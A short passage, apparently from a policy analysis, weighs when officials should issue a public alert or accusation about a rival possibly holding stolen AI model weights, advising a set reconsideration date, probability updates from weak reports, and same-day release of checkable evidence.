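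The harm done by waiting depends on the type of statement. A four-month delay could leave hospitals exposed if the statement is a general alert, but mostly delays sanctions if it is an accusation. An accusation is more urgent in some cases, for instance if the rival is about to sell the stolen model widely and accusing it publicly might deter buyers.

Officials can always find a reason to wait for one more source, so they should set a date to reconsider and write down what they expect to have learned by then. If the developer's check finds nothing and the agent's second report is no more specific than the first, officials should lower their estimate of the probability that the rival has the weights. If they name the rival, on the same day they should publish the evidence that outsiders can check, before people have made up their minds.
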